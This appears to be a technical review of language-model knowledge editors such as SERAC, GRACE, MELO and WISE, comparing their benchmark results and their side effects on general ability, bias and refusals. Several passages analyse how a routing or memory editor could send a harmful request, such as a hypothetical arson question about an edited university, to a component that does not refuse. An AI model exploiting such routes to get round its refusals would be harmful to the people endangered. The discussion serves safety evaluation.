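CrispEdit fine-tunes on the new facts and projects the gradient at every step. It rotates the gradient into the two sets of eigenvectors, sets the entries with high curvature to zero, and rotates the result back. With the threshold γ set to 0.7, it blocks directions in order of decreasing curvature until they account for at least 70% of the total. The experiments use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the actual step can leave the allowed directions unless the code projects again afterward.

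Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside CrispEdit's if both editors use the same layer and calibration data. If an update satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, the layer returns the same output for every calibration key, so the model's final scores don't change. Then JΔ = 0 for every example (treating Δ as a vector), so GΔ = 0. The reverse doesn't hold, because an update can change the layer's output without changing the final scores.

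The larger space comes with a weaker guarantee. An update of any size in AlphaEdit's exact null space preserves the layer's output for the calibration keys. For other updates in the null space of G, the proof covers only the quadratic approximation, so a large step could still change the model's answers. The theorem also has little bearing on AlphaEdit as people run it, since its default projector allows updates in nearly every direction. Ikram and colleagues accept that AlphaEdit needs a loose cutoff to make its edits, and blame that cutoff for the damage to general abilities.

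### 3,000 edits with CrispEdit

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them under the WILD protocol, in which the model writes its whole answer unaided. The first two columns give efficacy when the prompt includes an instruction to answer the question and when it contains only the question. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. LocBF-FT is ordinary fine-tuning confined to one carefully chosen layer, and CrispEdit-Seq is a version of CrispEdit that makes the edits in successive groups of 100.

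| Editor | With instruction | Bare question | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
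| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 53.6 |

CrispEdit succeeded on more of the edits than AlphaEdit and kept general abilities almost intact, while AlphaEdit lost 17 to 28 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. With 200 examples behind each benchmark score, AlphaEdit's losses are far too large to be due to chance, but differences of two or three points, such as CrispEdit's apparent gain on GSM8K, could easily be.

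CrispEdit-Seq is the fairer comparison for AlphaEdit, because the main version of CrispEdit processes all 3,000 facts at once. With the instruction, the two sequential editors were about equally effective, but CrispEdit-Seq did much less damage. LocBF-FT also preserved general abilities, without using curvature. It was weaker at making the edits, especially with the bare question, and after 10,000 edits its efficacy with the instruction had fallen to 53.5%, compared with 77.4% for CrispEdit.

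CrispEdit did less well in other tests. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 3,000 ZsRE edits with CrispEdit lowered the IFEval score from 48.3 to 32.8. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of recent changes to Wikidata, Llama answered 73.9% of bare questions correctly after AlphaEdit and 28.4% after CrispEdit.

CrispEdit also protected neighboring facts less well than AlphaEdit. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama, specificity under the older, teacher-forced scoring fell from 89.4% to 69.1% with AlphaEdit and to 55.2% with CrispEdit. A model can evidently keep its score on a mathematics test while confusing many of the facts close to its edits. One plausible reason for the gap between the methods is that AlphaEdit ties each change to the last token of the subject's name, while CrispEdit fine-tunes on the answer to the whole prompt. CrispEdit's edits may therefore attach partly to wording such as "is headquartered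 in", which the neighboring prompts share.

TruthfulQA is the closest these experiments come to a safety test, but the table suggests that it is nearly useless as one. After editing with MEMIT, the model solved no mathematics problems and followed no instructions, yet it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than the unedited model. Ikram and colleagues used a version that scores the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers, so a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence can still get about 50%. An unchanged TruthfulQA score is therefore no evidence that the edited model still refuses the requests it refused before.

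### What the calibration data covers

Each of these methods requires someone to choose which behavior to measure. ROME uses one phrase about the subject, MEND uses unrelated questions or passages of general text, FisherEdit uses MMLU, and CrispEdit uses Wikipedia. None of the four calibrates on harmful requests or on prompts about demographic groups. Ikram and colleagues mention safety as a future application, but they mean editing out harmful text, which is a different task from preserving refusals while facts change.

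The samples can also be very small. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) trained MEND with three unrelated inputs per edit. A small sample may be enough to protect general abilities. With FisherEdit, 50 MMLU questions gave nearly the same scores as 1,000. With CrispEdit, the IFEval score was 45.0 with no projection and 48.8 with 10 Wikipedia samples. With 50 samples it was 68.3, close to the unedited model's 69.3.

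Wikipedia text protected instruction following and mathematics, even though it exercises neither much. That is encouraging, but the fine-tuned models in this comparison often repeated a phrase such as "endangered species" until they reached the output limit, which would ruin almost any test result. Preventing this kind of collapse requires only a rough approximation of how the model writes. These experiments didn't measure whether the same approximation covers the decision to refuse a particular request.

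Adding a few harmful requests to the calibration set might not help much. If they make up 1% of the examples, they may contribute only a small share of the total curvature, and CrispEdit with γ = 0.7 can leave open directions that carry up to 30% of it. FisherEdit has a further problem. It estimates Fisher information by squaring the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, and this estimate protects a refusal less when the model refuses more reliably. In the example with a single number z, if refusal is the correct answer and has probability 0.95, the squared gradient is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, about one-nineteenth of the true Fisher information.

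A separate limit for each kind of behavior would deal with the averaging problem. In the earlier example, the divergence over the harmful requests alone is 2.65 nats, which no reasonable limit would allow. The editor would have to measure this divergence on the edited model, since the quadratic approximation is inaccurate for changes that large.

Fairness is harder to protect this way, because small changes can matter if they all favor the same group. Suppose a model chooses between two equally qualified job applicants of different ethnicity with probability 0.50 each, and after an edit it favors one group by 0.55 to 0.45. The divergence on each prompt is only 0.005 nats, a fifth of the mild change in the table above. Over thousands of applications, the edit would still give one group a steady advantage. An editor meant to prevent this would do better to penalize the gap between the groups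 directly.

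## SERAC: storing edits outside the model and routing questions to them

Editors that use projections or penalties still change weights that every input passes through. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps edits in a separate list and compares each question with that list to decide which of two models should answer.

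### The memory, the classifier and the second model

SERAC adds three parts to the original model. The edit memory stores edits as text, at about 3 KB each. The scope classifier g takes a stored edit z and a new input x, and estimates the probability that x is within the scope of z. The counterfactual model h takes the same pair and produces the answer that would be correct if the edit were true.

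For each input, SERAC finds the stored edit z* with the highest score. The output is then

f(x) = h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5
f(x) = f_base(x) otherwise

where f_base is the original model. The order of the edits doesn't matter, since each one is just another entry in the list.

The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the input into vectors and uses the negative of their squared distance as the log probability. A probability of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a squared distance of log 2, or about 0.69. (GRACE also matches by distance, but it compares vectors inside the edited model.) A slower version reads the edit and the input together, which helps when they differ only in a number or a date.

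Mitchell and colleagues trained the two networks separately, using edits paired with related inputs x_in and unrelated inputs x_out. With E for the average over the training data, the losses are

classifier: −E[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]
counterfactual model: −E[log p_h(y_in | z, x_in)]

where y_in is the correct answer after the edit. Only related inputs appear in the second loss, so the counterfactual model never learns what to do with a question that reaches it by mistake.

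### Three questions

One edit in the paper changes the class of the USS Lawrence to "Gearing-class destroyer". The scores below are invented, but the questions come from the paper's datasets.

| Question | Score | Model that answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: was USS Lawrence a Paulding-class destroyer? | 0.94 | Counterfactual | "False", as the edit implies |
| What continent is Mount Whillans on? | 0.001 | Original | Same as before |
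| What class was USS Sumner? | 0.48 | Original | Same as before |

The first question needs some reasoning, because repeating the stored answer would be wrong. The third was nearly routed to the counterfactual model. If its score rose from 0.48 to 0.52, that model would answer instead, and would probably assign USS Sumner the class stored for USS Lawrence.

The counterfactual model correctly answered 4.2% of hard unrelated questions like this one and 12.3% of easy ones, so a false match usually produces a wrong answer.

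### The 2022 results

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on four tasks, including question answering (QA), a harder version of it (QA-hard) and fact-checking (FC). QA uses ZsRE questions and their paraphrases. QA-hard adds questions whose answers follow from the edit, as well as unrelated questions that resemble it. FC is built from Wikipedia revisions.

ConvSent changes a chatbot's attitude to a topic. The original chatbot was nearly always negative about vaccines, and after the edit "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive" it was consistently positive. ConvSent deliberately edits something close to a disposition, though only for one topic at a time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that governments could use such edits to make chatbots produce propaganda.

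The table gives edit success and then drawdown, which is the share of unrelated inputs on which the answer changed. For ConvSent, drawdown is a KL divergence. Each test applied ten edits at once, except ConvSent, which used five.

| Task | Original model | Fine-tuning | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | T5-large | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.986 / 0.009 |
| QA-hard | T5-large | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
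| FC | BERT-base | 0.601 / 0.002 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
| ConvSent | BlenderBot-90M | Not applicable | 0.494 / 2.149 | 0.991 / 0 |

SERAC had much higher edit success than the other methods, and its performance on QA barely dropped when the memory grew to 75 edits. The models in the original experiments were all tiny by current standards, with at most 770 million parameters.

Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On QA-hard, it missed 14.5% of the hard related questions, so those got the old answer, and it wrongly matched 3.3% of the hard unrelated ones to an edit. On FC, it wrongly matched 29.4% of the hard unrelated claims. One of those claims differs from its edit mainly in covering the years 1995 to 2017 instead of 1995 to 2018.

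### What the guarantee covers

If every stored edit scores below 0.5 for an input, SERAC returns exactly what the original model would have. This preserves all of the model's behavior on that input, including refusals and faults such as demographic biases, and it needs no calibration data. The guarantee is much stronger than AlphaEdit's, which covers one matrix and a sample of keys.

The guarantee applies to each input separately. In a chat, the answer to an input that matches a stored edit becomes part of the next input, so later answers can change even if no later input matches an edit.

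SERAC does not change the model's behavior on unmatched inputs, so its protection depends on how many unrelated inputs are wrongly matched to an edit. On easy unrelated questions in QA-hard, the classifier was wrong 0.4% of the time. At that rate, a service that receives a million questions a day, 1,000 of them about edited facts, would wrongly reroute about 4,000 unrelated questions, roughly four times the number about edited facts.

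A larger memory gives each question more chances to match. If each edit independently has probability p of matching an unrelated question, then with n edits the rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the 0.4% applies to a memory of ten edits, which makes p about 0.0004:

| Edits in memory | False-match rate | Rerouted per million unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 39,000 |
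| 1,000 | 33% | 330,000 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 982,000 |

The rate at which unrelated questions are wrongly matched to an edit probably grows more slowly than this, because similar edits tend to match the same questions. But the rate can't fall as the memory grows unless the classifier improves, because adding an edit never lowers a question's highest score.

### A harmful request about an edited subject

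When a question matches a stored edit, SERAC answers it with a second model instead of the original. For QA, the second model was T5-small, a smaller relative of the original, and for the other tasks it was about as large as the original. This model is trained only to give the answer implied by the edit, so there is no reason to expect it to refuse requests that the original would refuse.

Suppose the memory holds the edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, and a user asks how to set fire to the university without being caught. The edit is irrelevant to this request, so the request should go to the original model, which would refuse. But the request names the edited subject, which makes a false match more likely. After a false match, T5-small would probably reply with a short phrase such as "Glasgow", which isn't a refusal but wouldn't help the user commit arson. A counterfactual model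 that could write detailed instructions would be more dangerous.

Even a perfect scope classifier wouldn't solve this. If a user asks which city to travel to in order to burn down Gazi University, the edit changes the answer, so SERAC sends the request to the counterfactual model by design. A developer could reduce the risk by checking whether the original model refuses the request, and only then consulting the memory.

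All of this is inferred from the design, and no one appears to have directly tested refusals on matched questions. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists SERAC among its editors, but its safety results cover only methods that change the weights. The nearest evidence comes from routers that save money by sending easy prompts to a cheaper, weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that these routers sent most harmful prompts to the weaker model, which was easier to trick into answering.

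### The 2024 debiasing study

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, used SERAC and six other editors to reduce stereotypes in LLaMA-2-7B. They collected 929 pairs of sentences in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and edited it to prefer the other one. The results for single edits, in percent, include two tests of generalization:

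| Editor | Edit success | Unrelated predictions kept | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.25 | 99.62 | 97.95 | 2.80 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 74.32 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 97.38 | 94.62 | 4.95 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 96.73 | 81.38 | 6.24 |

The forward test measures whether the edited, less stereotyped sentence scores higher than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one. The backward test checks whether paraphrases of the edited sentence also score higher than the stereotyped versions. Every editor did badly on the backward test, so the edits seem to have promoted one sentence more than the idea it expresses.

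The backward test is also very strict. A single losing comparison among the paraphrases counts as a failure, and a sentence's probability depends on its length and wording as well as its content. A score of 2.80% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the paraphrases failed.

When Yan and colleagues applied the edits one after another, SERAC kept nearly 100% success on the edited pairs, while the other editors' success fell toward 40%. (They left out IKE, which handles only single edits.) However, two other results suggest that SERAC's classifier was matching far too many questions to stored edits.

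After edits about race alone, SERAC also reversed the model's preference on 23% of gender pairs, 34% of religion pairs and 28% of profession pairs. The original model preferred the stereotyped sentence in every one of these pairs, and SERAC can change an answer only when the input matches a stored edit, so at least 23% of the gender pairs must have matched an edit about race. Yan and colleagues describe such transfer as generalization across types of bias. It may be welcome when the aim is to reduce bias in general, but the same behavior in a factual editor would be a serious error.

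SERAC's scores on general tests fell too. Accuracy dropped from 31.4% to 17.6% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, and from 69.1% to 38.7% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a word refers to. If matches with stored edits caused the drops, they affected at least 13.8% of the OpenbookQA questions and 30.4% of the WinoGrande ones, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of questions affected. A fault in the test setup could also explain the drops, but changes to the original model could not, because SERAC doesn't make any.

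The score on CrowS-Pairs, a separate bias test, improved from 66.9 to 54.5, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes. This is weak evidence that SERAC made LLaMA-2 fairer, because SERAC probably sent so many of the questions to another model.

### Routing errors in newer editors

In *When to Write and When to Suppress*, Zhang and Huang (2026) compared several ways of matching questions to stored edits. A rule that looks for the subject's name left 98% of CounterFact's neighborhood prompts alone, because they are about other subjects. On ZsRE, where their test prompts often kept the subject and changed the question, the same rule left none alone. Matching by the similarity of text embeddings left 90% alone on ZsRE but only 49% on CounterFact.

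They also built a harder set of CounterFact prompts, including questions that mention the edited subject but ask about something else. Matching by subject chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 99% for a small trained network. The network's result is encouraging for the arson example, although none of these tests were designed around harmful requests.

Setting a higher confidence threshold may not reduce false matches. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, built INLAY, an editor that stores each answer in a table and, when a question matches, raises the scores of that answer's tokens as the original model writes. Recalibrating INLAY's matching check on retrieved edits changed the false-match rate only from 18.33% to 18.22%. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong matches already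 scored above 0.97. In a separate test, checking whether a question concerned the stored relation as well as the stored subject lowered the rate of unwanted matches from 97% to 67%.

Singh also argues that a classifier can't improve its score on the usual benchmarks by rejecting a match. Across 1,689 questions from three datasets, answering without the memory was never the only correct choice, because every question asked about an edited fact. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the memory for half of the questions, answering without the memory became the only correct choice for 52 of them.

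The argument holds for those questions but not for the benchmarks as a whole. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts should match no edit, and they did reveal false matches by INLAY. Its specificity was about 82%, compared with 100% for the unedited model, even though the memory held only one edit at a time.

### Putting the edit in the prompt

A system can also retrieve an edit and add it to the original model's prompt, so it doesn't need a counterfactual model. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this in 2022 with SERAC's own classifier, edit success on QA was 0.487, compared with 0.986 for SERAC. T5-large often failed to use the text it was given. Newer models are much better at using retrieved text. When Zhang and Huang added retrieved edits to Llama-3.1-8B's prompts, its accuracy across edited and unrelated CounterFact prompts rose from 41% to 79%.

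Singh found that this approach also did best on RippleEdits. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, on facts that follow from an edit and on other facts about the same subject:

| Method | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Edit in the prompt | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| INLAY | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6 | 9.3 |

INLAY can return a stored answer but can't use it in reasoning, whereas a fact in the prompt is available to the model from the start. Even with the fact in the prompt, the model got fewer than half of the consequences right.

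Questions that combine several facts also require the system to recognize when no edit applies. On MQuAKE, INLAY first searched for an edit at every step and stopped if it found none, although most chains contained only one edited fact. This method scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% for answering in a single step. Having the original model answer the steps with no matching edit raised the score to 47.5%.

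A retrieval-based editor can retrieve the wrong fact, or retrieve the right one and reason from it incorrectly. In one case from *HyperPatch* (2026), an editor of this kind, the memory held an edit naming Narendra Modi as director of the BBC. The system correctly identified the BBC as a person's employer, but then retrieved other facts about the BBC instead of the one about its director. In another case, it retrieved the right fact and still answered incorrectly. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) addresses both steps with worked examples that show how to pick out the relevant edit and reason from it.

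The original model still writes the answer, so its safety training remains in place, but added text can weaken that training's effect. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with the passages, and was 7.9% even when the passages were safe. A single passage could change a model's behavior. The effect varied widely between models. With safe passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

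In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by controlling which passages each model received. All five models gave the most harmful answers when a passage contained the requested information. When passages covered the same topic but lacked the answer, the rate of harmful answers stayed near or below its usual level in three models, rose slightly in one and rose clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B. Irrelevant passages produced the fewest harmful answers, so longer prompts alone don't explain the effect.

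A retrieved edit about Gazi University's location would resemble an on-topic passage that lacks the answer to the arson question, so whether the question was still refused would probably depend on the model. These experiments didn't test edited facts, and an edit of one short sentence may have less effect than the passages they used.

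## GRACE and other editors that add a small memory inside the model

SERAC sends matched questions to a second model, but an editor can also place the memory inside the original model. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a list of entries, called a codebook, to a single layer. An entry can overwrite the layer's output, but the model's weights never change.

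### How GRACE stores an edit

Each codebook entry has three parts:

- The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model got the edited prompt wrong.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The radius sets how close a new input must be to the key to receive the value.

For an input whose vector at that layer is h, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ. The layer then returns

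vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ
f(h) otherwise

where f is the layer's ordinary computation and εᵢ is the radius of that entry. If the nearest key is too far away, the model gives exactly the answer it gave before. In GPT-style models, GRACE replaces the vector only at the last token of the prompt. It finds the value by gradient descent, adjusting v for 100 steps so that the later layers produce the new answer.

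A new edit at distance d from the nearest key triggers one of three rules. Here ε₀ is the default radius for new entries.

1. **Add.** If d is greater than εᵢ + ε₀, or the codebook is empty, GRACE creates an entry with radius ε₀.
2. **Expand.** If the edit is closer than that and has the same answer as the existing entry, GRACE widens the existing radius to include it.
3. **Split.** If the edit is that close but has a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

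The paper is inconsistent about expansion. Its text widens the radius just enough to reach the new edit, while its pseudocode always adds ε₀.

### An example with radius 1

Suppose the codebook has one entry, with a radius of 1, that changes Gazi University's location to Glasgow. A question at distance 0.8 receives the stored value, and a question at distance 1.2 passes through unchanged. Passing the second question through is correct if it is about another university, but wrong if it paraphrases the edit. GRACE checks only the distance, so it handles both cases the same way.

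Now suppose a second edit arrives at distance 1.2, and ε₀ is also 1. Since 1.2 is less than 1 + 1, GRACE either expands the old entry or splits it:

| Answer of the second edit | Rule | Old radius becomes | New entry's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | Expand | About 1.2 (text) or 2 (pseudocode) | No new entry |
| Something else | Split | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After a split, the question at distance 0.8 is outside the old entry's radius, so the second edit has undone the first one for that question. The question now receives the second edit's value if it lies directly between the two keys, 0.4 from the new one, or the original model's answer if it lies on the far side of the old key.

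### What the radius trades away

Hartvigsen and colleagues varied the default radius on a 60-million-parameter T5 model. Small radii preserved the model's original question answering best but required many entries. With ε₀ = 0.1, 1,000 inputs produced 547 entries, and about 60% of unseen paraphrases eventually fell within an entry's radius. Larger radii covered more paraphrases with fewer entries, but also covered more unrelated questions.

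The main test on T5 used ε₀ = 0.5 and 1,000 edits, with five wordings of each of 200 questions. GRACE needed only 137 entries, partly because questions with the same answer can share one. After editing, the F1 score was 0.96 on the edited questions, while the score on the model's original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

GRACE did more damage to a BERT model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. Accuracy on documents from the model's original task fell from 0.99 to 0.81 after 381 edits. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so at least 18% of those documents must fall inside the radius of some edit.

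GRACE generalized much worse in a later test by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, who gave the editor one wording of each ZsRE fact. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edits | Edited prompts correct | Paraphrases correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

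Wang and colleagues suggest that paraphrases aren't close enough to any key. That fits the first row, because the unedited model also scored 0.36 on these facts, but it can't explain the later rows. A paraphrase that matches no key gets the original answer, so the score should have stayed near 0.36. It fell to 0.08, so at least 28% of the paraphrases must have received a changed answer, most likely from an entry for a different fact.

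ZsRE's questions are formulaic ("Which continent is Berkner Island in?"), so questions about different subjects may produce similar vectors. The unrelated questions used to measure locality came from a dataset of real web searches, which are worded quite differently, so a perfect locality score didn't reveal that GRACE was mixing up its edits.

### High specificity with few successful edits

In *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues compared GRACE and WISE with other editors after about 1,000 CounterFact edits. The scores are efficacy, generalization and specificity, in percent:

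| Model | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.8 / 26.2 / 78.1 | 43.6 / 42.3 / 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.2 / 41.9 / 64.6 | 44.2 / 45.2 / 61.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 39.2 / 42.0 / 64.1 | 39.3 / 42.1 / 63.8 |

GRACE's specificity of 78.1% on Llama-3 is the highest in that comparison, but this seems to be because few of its edits succeeded. After editing with GRACE, the model preferred the false answer on 21.84% of edited prompts (GRACE's efficacy) and 21.87% of neighboring ones (100% minus its specificity). An editor that made its edits without changing the answers to neighboring prompts would show a large gap between these two figures. With AlphaEdit, they were 99.79% and 26.75%.

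The comparison doesn't include the unedited models, so it's unclear how much specificity GRACE lost. It's also unclear why so few edits worked, when GRACE recalled more than 90% of its edits in the tests on T5 and LLaMA-2. The cause could be the radius or the way the test presents its prompts. GRACE has to recognize the vector at the last token of the prompt, so a test that runs the prompt and the answer through the model together could make it check the vector at the wrong token.

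### The reported collapse of Llama2-7B

Li and colleagues report that Llama2-7B's MMLU score fell from 0.459 to 0.240 after 50 CounterFact edits with GRACE, and to 0 after 100. GRACE's design should make such a drop very unlikely. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 0.25, so a score of 0 would require nearly every question to fall inside some entry's radius and receive a value that ruined the answer.

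A radius that is too large could in principle do this. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, so their last-token vectors may be similar enough for one entry to apply to most of them. Li and colleagues used the default settings of EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit. Wang and colleagues found no change in unrelated answers after 1,000 edits to the same base model, but they tested short factual questions. The closest evidence on exams comes from the medical study discussed earlier, where models kept 76% to 93% of their correct off-topic answers after a single GRACE edit.

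The software used for the benchmarks is a less likely cause. Li and colleagues ran them on vLLM, a program for serving models quickly, and note that it may not support the module GRACE adds. But if vLLM had ignored the module, the scores would have stayed at the unedited model's level.

The published scores suggest another explanation. They are shown below with ROME's scores from the same table. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and CSQA tests common sense.

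| Edits | Editor | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ROME | 0.4572 | 0.1448 | 0.3970 | 0.5864 |
| 10 | GRACE | 0.4272 | 0.1048 | 0.3872 | 0.5264 |
| 20 | ROME | 0.4415 | 0.1486 | 0.3815 | 0.5627 |
| 20 | GRACE | 0.3815 | 0.8860 | 0.3315 | 0.5027 |
| 50 | ROME | 0.2701 | 0.0417 | 0.2835 | 0.2031 |
| 50 | GRACE | 0.2401 | 0.0417 | 0.2635 | 0.1331 |

In ten of the twelve pairs, the two editors' scores have the same last two digits. If the scores came from separate runs, each match would have about a 1 in 100 chance. One of the two exceptions, GRACE's 0.8860 on GSM8K, is almost certainly a misprint, because the unedited model scored 0.1440.

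GRACE's CSQA scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. The test has 1,221 questions, and ROME's scores match 716, 687 and 248 correct answers. GRACE's score of 0.5264 falls between 642 correct answers (0.5258) and 643 (0.5266), and its other two scores don't match whole numbers either.

These figures therefore don't look like the results of a separate GRACE run on the stated benchmarks. The paper doesn't discuss them, and they may come from an error in preparing the table. The reported collapse shouldn't count as evidence against GRACE until someone repeats the test.

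### MELO: switching on small adapters

GRACE gives every input within a radius the same vector. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MELO*, instead switch on a small set of extra weights, so the result can still depend on the input. They use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = Wx + BAx (up to a scaling constant)

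Each batch of edits trains its own columns of B and the matching rows of A, usually two or four of each. Later batches train different ones, so they can't overwrite earlier edits.

MELO chooses among these blocks using a database of clusters, each with a center and a radius. If an input falls inside the nearest cluster, MELO finds the closest stored edit there and switches on that edit's block. Otherwise it sets BA to zero, so the original model runs unchanged.

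MELO's rules for adding and expanding clusters resemble GRACE's. When two nearby edits have different answers, MELO shrinks the older cluster and removes from its database any edits left outside it. Larger starting radii produced fewer clusters but more of these conflicts, so MELO forgot more edits.

Yu and colleagues compared MELO with GRACE on the same tasks, using figures for GRACE that match the original paper's:

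| Task | Measure | GRACE | MELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court documents (BERT) | Original task / edits | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.92 |
| ZsRE (T5-Small) | Original task / edits / paraphrases | 0.69 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.98 / 0.97 |

After MELO's edits, T5 still scored 0.72 on its original task, the same as the unedited model. MELO was also about 50 times faster on T5, because it learns edits in batches. In a third test, which edited GPT2-XL to correct false statements in biographies written by GPT-3, MELO learned the corrections better but preserved the model's behavior on ordinary text slightly less well.

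The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models. Sharing a block between edits creates a risk that GRACE doesn't have. In the ZsRE tests, each block learned 100 edits, so a question that wrongly matches one edit runs through weights trained on all 100.

### WISE: a second copy of one weight matrix

WISE copies the output matrix W of one MLP layer and makes all its edits in the copy, W′. For each input, it decides which of the two to use by measuring how much the copy would change the layer's output:

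s = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

where k is the input's key at that layer. If s is above a threshold, the layer uses W′, and otherwise it uses W.

For a preserved key, s is the leakage that AlphaEdit tries to prevent. WISE removes it completely when it is small, but an unrelated input with a large s receives the whole change. Training therefore has to keep s low for unrelated inputs. With s₀ for an unrelated input and s₁ for an edit, WISE adds this penalty to the usual loss on the new answer:

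max(0, s₀ − α) + max(0, β − s₁) + max(0, γ − (s₁ − s₀))

The three terms push unrelated scores below α, push edit scores above β, and keep the two at least γ apart. This requires examples of unrelated inputs, so WISE again depends on someone choosing what to protect.

The threshold is the lowest score of any edit so far, so it never rises. Suppose the edits score 12 and 15, and an unrelated question scores 8. The question is below the threshold of 12, so it uses the original matrix. If a later edit scores 7, the threshold drops to 7, and the same question uses the edited copy.

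To keep edits from interfering with each other, WISE divides them into groups and trains each group on a random part of the copy. With two groups that each use a fifth of the weights, only 4% of the weights belong to both. WISE then merges the changes, and where they conflict in sign, it keeps only those with the dominant sign.

These are Wang and colleagues' results after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B:

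| Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT, in one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| WISE without the routing penalty | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

WISE succeeds somewhat less often than GRACE on the edited prompts, but it handles paraphrases far better. Its routing penalty lowers scores on the edits by about seven points and keeps locality 28 points higher. WISE adds only 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its running time.

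For longer runs of edits, WISE can keep several edited copies and choose the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, the average of the three measures was 0.73. It would have been 0.82 if WISE had always chosen the right copy, so choosing the wrong one caused a substantial part of the loss.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 results are much less favorable. On Llama-3, the model edited with WISE preferred the false answer on 43.6% of edited prompts and 38.4% of neighboring ones. CounterFact's neighboring prompts, which also caused false matches in INLAY, are much closer to the edits than web searches are, so WISE's router probably separates them from the edits less reliably. That doesn't explain why most of the edits failed.

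### Refusals inside the radius

The papers that introduced GRACE and MELO don't test refusals or demographic bias. WISE's main experiments cover question answering, false statements and text about recent topics, and Li and colleagues' safety results don't include GRACE. Hartvigsen and colleagues mention hate speech as something developers might want to remove by editing, and warn that an attacker could use an editor to increase it.

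GRACE and MELO leave refusals unchanged for requests that match no entry, and WISE does the same when it routes a request to the original matrix. As with SERAC, refusals are at risk when a harmful request is about an edited subject, such as the arson request about Gazi University.

GRACE would probably handle a false match worst. It replaces the last token's vector with one trained only to produce "Glasgow", which could erase information that would have led the model to refuse. Later layers can still attend to the rest of the request, so the model might refuse anyway. WISE changes one matrix and MELO adds small adjustments to a few, so more of the model's safety training stays active. But a matched request still passes through weights that both methods train only on new facts, not to preserve refusals.

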